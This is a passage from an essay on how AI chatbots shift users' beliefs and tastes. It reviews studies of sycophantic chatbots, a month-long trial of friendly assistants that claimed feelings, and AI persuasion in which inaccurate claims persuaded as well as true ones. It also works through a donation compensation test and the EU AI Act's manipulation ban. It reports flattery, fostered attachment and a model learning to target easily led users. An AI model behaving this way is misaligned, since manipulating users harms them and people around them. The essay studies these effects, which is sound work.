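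Sharma and colleagues separate false beliefs from borrowed value judgements, which is close to the distinction between a change of information and a change of taste. They judge the harm of borrowed value judgements against a person's own deeper values, which they assume are fairly steady across situations. Those deeper values are also a baseline, and a single conversation provides little evidence of what someone valued before it began. If the person has talked to the assistant every day for a year, their deeper values may also have changed.

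### The other side of a quarrel

A user's approval of a chatbot doesn't measure how the conversation affects other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds, with either a flattering chatbot or one that was readier to disagree. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

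Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2026 with a further experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. Their results fit a change of belief better than a change of taste. A man who thinks he did nothing wrong sees no reason to apologise, even if he cares about his friend as much as ever. The researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, so it is harder to say whether the new beliefs were false. Flattery had a larger effect in a separate experiment, which used written scenarios where online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

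In an efficiency test, the friend's loss would count as an externality. If the man values the flattering answer at $5 more than a frank one, and the missing apology costs his friend $20, the flattery fails a compensation test, and reaching that result doesn't require choosing between old and new tastes. A company that relies on ratings and repeat visits will record only the man's $5 gain.

### A month with a friendly assistant

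In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks, because a brief experiment can't show whether someone who keeps returning to a chatbot benefits from it. Participants talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to set it at one of five levels, from distant to friendly. At the friendly end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. The researchers also varied at random whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations.

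At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Those with a friendly version were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. At the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future.

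The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, which covered mood and anxiety, or on a measure of loneliness and social ties. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval extending 0.05 standard deviations either side. An effect as large as the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook would probably have shown up. But this compares a friendly assistant with a distant one, so it doesn't measure the effect of having an assistant at all.

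Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their attachment rose while their enjoyment fell. But about a quarter of people would have fit this pattern if each measure had gone up or down at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the assistant, so some of it may have been a response to losing it.

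Use and willingness to pay can therefore both grow without any growth in enjoyment. Suppose a companion app costs £10 a month. Nora would have paid £8 at the start, and after a month she would pay £14. Measured by her willingness to pay, a monthly loss of £2 has become a gain of £4. But if she enjoys the app no more than before, the extra £6 is what she would pay to avoid missing it. The app created that discomfort, much as TikTok's popularity made being left out unpleasant. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that choices are weaker evidence of welfare when an AI system helped to create the wants behind them.

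The trial did not measure what people would pay at the end of the month, so Nora's figures are only an illustration. It also can't show whether the wish for more companionship was a new taste. People who used a friendly version were 5 points more likely to believe AI systems are really conscious, and 11 points more likely to say AI seems conscious. Someone who thinks the assistant will miss her has a new reason to come back, even if she values friendship as much as before. Neither the belief nor the wish for companionship changed detectably among people who talked to the assistant only once and answered the same questions a month later.

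### Persuasion that fades

Persuasion experiments make the change easier to date, because researchers can measure people's views immediately before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three, either an AI system or a person tried to change participants' minds about a policy. The AI changed their views more than ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers or elite debaters, including four world champions, did. After the researchers used the same system to coach the debaters, the gap narrowed slightly, then stayed at about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

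The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders, human and AI, that made more claims changed people's minds more. This suggests the AI worked mainly by changing beliefs, though the new beliefs may not have been true. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A long list of claims might also persuade people who take in none of them, because it makes the case look strong.

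Most of the change had faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An analyst who had asked people on the day of the experiment what they would pay for a policy might have found a large shift in demand, most of which would have disappeared within the year.

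### Scoring a donation

In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The first group gave about 21p more on average than those who discussed something unrelated. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, increased donations by less than 7p.

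To see how a compensation test would score such a gift, suppose Leo gives 60p and the children gain the full amount. Having given it is worth 20p to him by his tastes before the conversation and 75p by his tastes immediately afterwards. Suppose also that the conversation used 30p of somebody's time or computing.

| | Leo's tastes before (pence) | Leo's tastes after (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| Money Leo gives up | −60 | −60 |
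| What having given is worth to Leo | +20 | +75 |
| Gain to the children | +60 | +60 |
| Cost of the conversation | −30 | −30 |
| Net result | −10 | +45 |

The gift fails the test by Leo's earlier tastes and passes by his later ones. If an AI could hold the conversation for 5p, the gift would pass by both, with net gains of 15p and 70p. The children gain the 60p that Leo loses, so only his feelings about the gift and the cost of the conversation affect the total. By his earlier tastes he would still be 40p worse off, and the children could compensate him only by handing back most of the money. The test protects someone in his position less as persuasion becomes cheaper.

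Some economists would leave out the second row, because Leo may value the gift only for the good it does the children, whose gain is already in the table. The net result is then −30p whatever his tastes, and every fundraising conversation that costs anything fails the test. In the experiment, each canvasser earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation. We can infer little from this about real fundraising, where a donor may give far more than £1.

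If Leo learned that 60p would do more good than he had thought, the second column is the right one. If the AI exaggerated, both columns may be wrong, and the analyst needs to know what he would have given after hearing the truth. The analyst has to choose between the columns only if the conversation made Leo care more about the same children without changing his beliefs about the facts.

In a follow-up about four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the same choice. Neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave this time. A lasting new taste for giving should have shown up in these donations, and so should a lasting belief that giving does a lot of good, unless people had forgotten what they heard. The 75p therefore looks more like the effect of a recent conversation than a settled preference. But someone who doesn't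 give again may still be glad he gave once, so the researchers would have had to ask Leo whether he wanted his 60p back to find out if he regretted giving it.

### What the European ban requires

European law bans some manipulation by AI systems without adding up gains and losses. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

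The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" sets a baseline much like the natural shift, but for one decision instead of a whole set of preferences. That makes the baseline easier to estimate, though an experiment still measures only the average effect. It can't identify which of the people who gave to Save the Children would have done so anyway, and a court deciding an individual's case might need to know that.

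Because the law requires harm as well as influence, a court doesn't have to decide whether the person's old or new tastes are the right ones. The donations would almost certainly be legal, because the AI gave people reasons and they could lose at most £1. A chatbot that lies about a booking clearly uses deception, but whether the ban applies would depend on how much the lie harmed the traveller. Harm to others counts too, so a court could consider the friend who never got an apology, although it is unlikely to call one missing apology significant harm.

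The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They say the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it to. A model trained on thumbs-up clicks could learn such techniques. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's ability to decide.

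This scheme handles slow changes of taste poorly. The seller who led Helen from tea to coffee in ten steps told her no lies, and she made an informed decision at each step. The same would be true of a companion app that made Nora a little fonder of it each week. If it did so openly, the ban would probably not apply, even if she ended up with an attachment she would have refused at the start. A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It wouldn't obviously cover the easily led users that the model in the simulation learned to identify.

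### Influence people ask for

A rule strict enough to stop Helen's seller might also stop a good teacher. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. In its guidelines, the Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits are greater. This is sensible, but it judges the chatbot by its effect on health rather than by what the smoker wants while he is craving a cigarette.

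Some evidence suggests that chatbots can influence people for the better. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them. They also cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. These are mostly changes of belief, which an analyst can check against the facts. Persuading a conspiracy theorist with true evidence can therefore be defended even if he isn't grateful afterwards.

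Therapy and tutoring are harder to judge because they aim at habits and motivation as well as knowledge. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests how a company could miss a good tutor, though it isn't a fair test of therapy because its assistant had no therapeutic training. People came to like the distant versions gradually, so a company that compared first conversations would have rejected those versions. A tutor who makes a pupil work through a problem may likewise get a worse rating at the end of the hour than one who supplies the answer.

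Asking clients beforehand what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot keeps serving his initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Human therapists often avoid this problem by agreeing on a goal and leaving the method open. Charlie might object to every challenge to his thinking and still want to be less anxious, and a chatbot could treat that wish as the baseline while his other preferences change. This works as long as the goal stays the same. If he decides after three months that he would rather be left alone with his anxiety, the chatbot has to work out whether he has learned something about himself or is having a bad week, and a thumbs-down would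 look the same in both cases.
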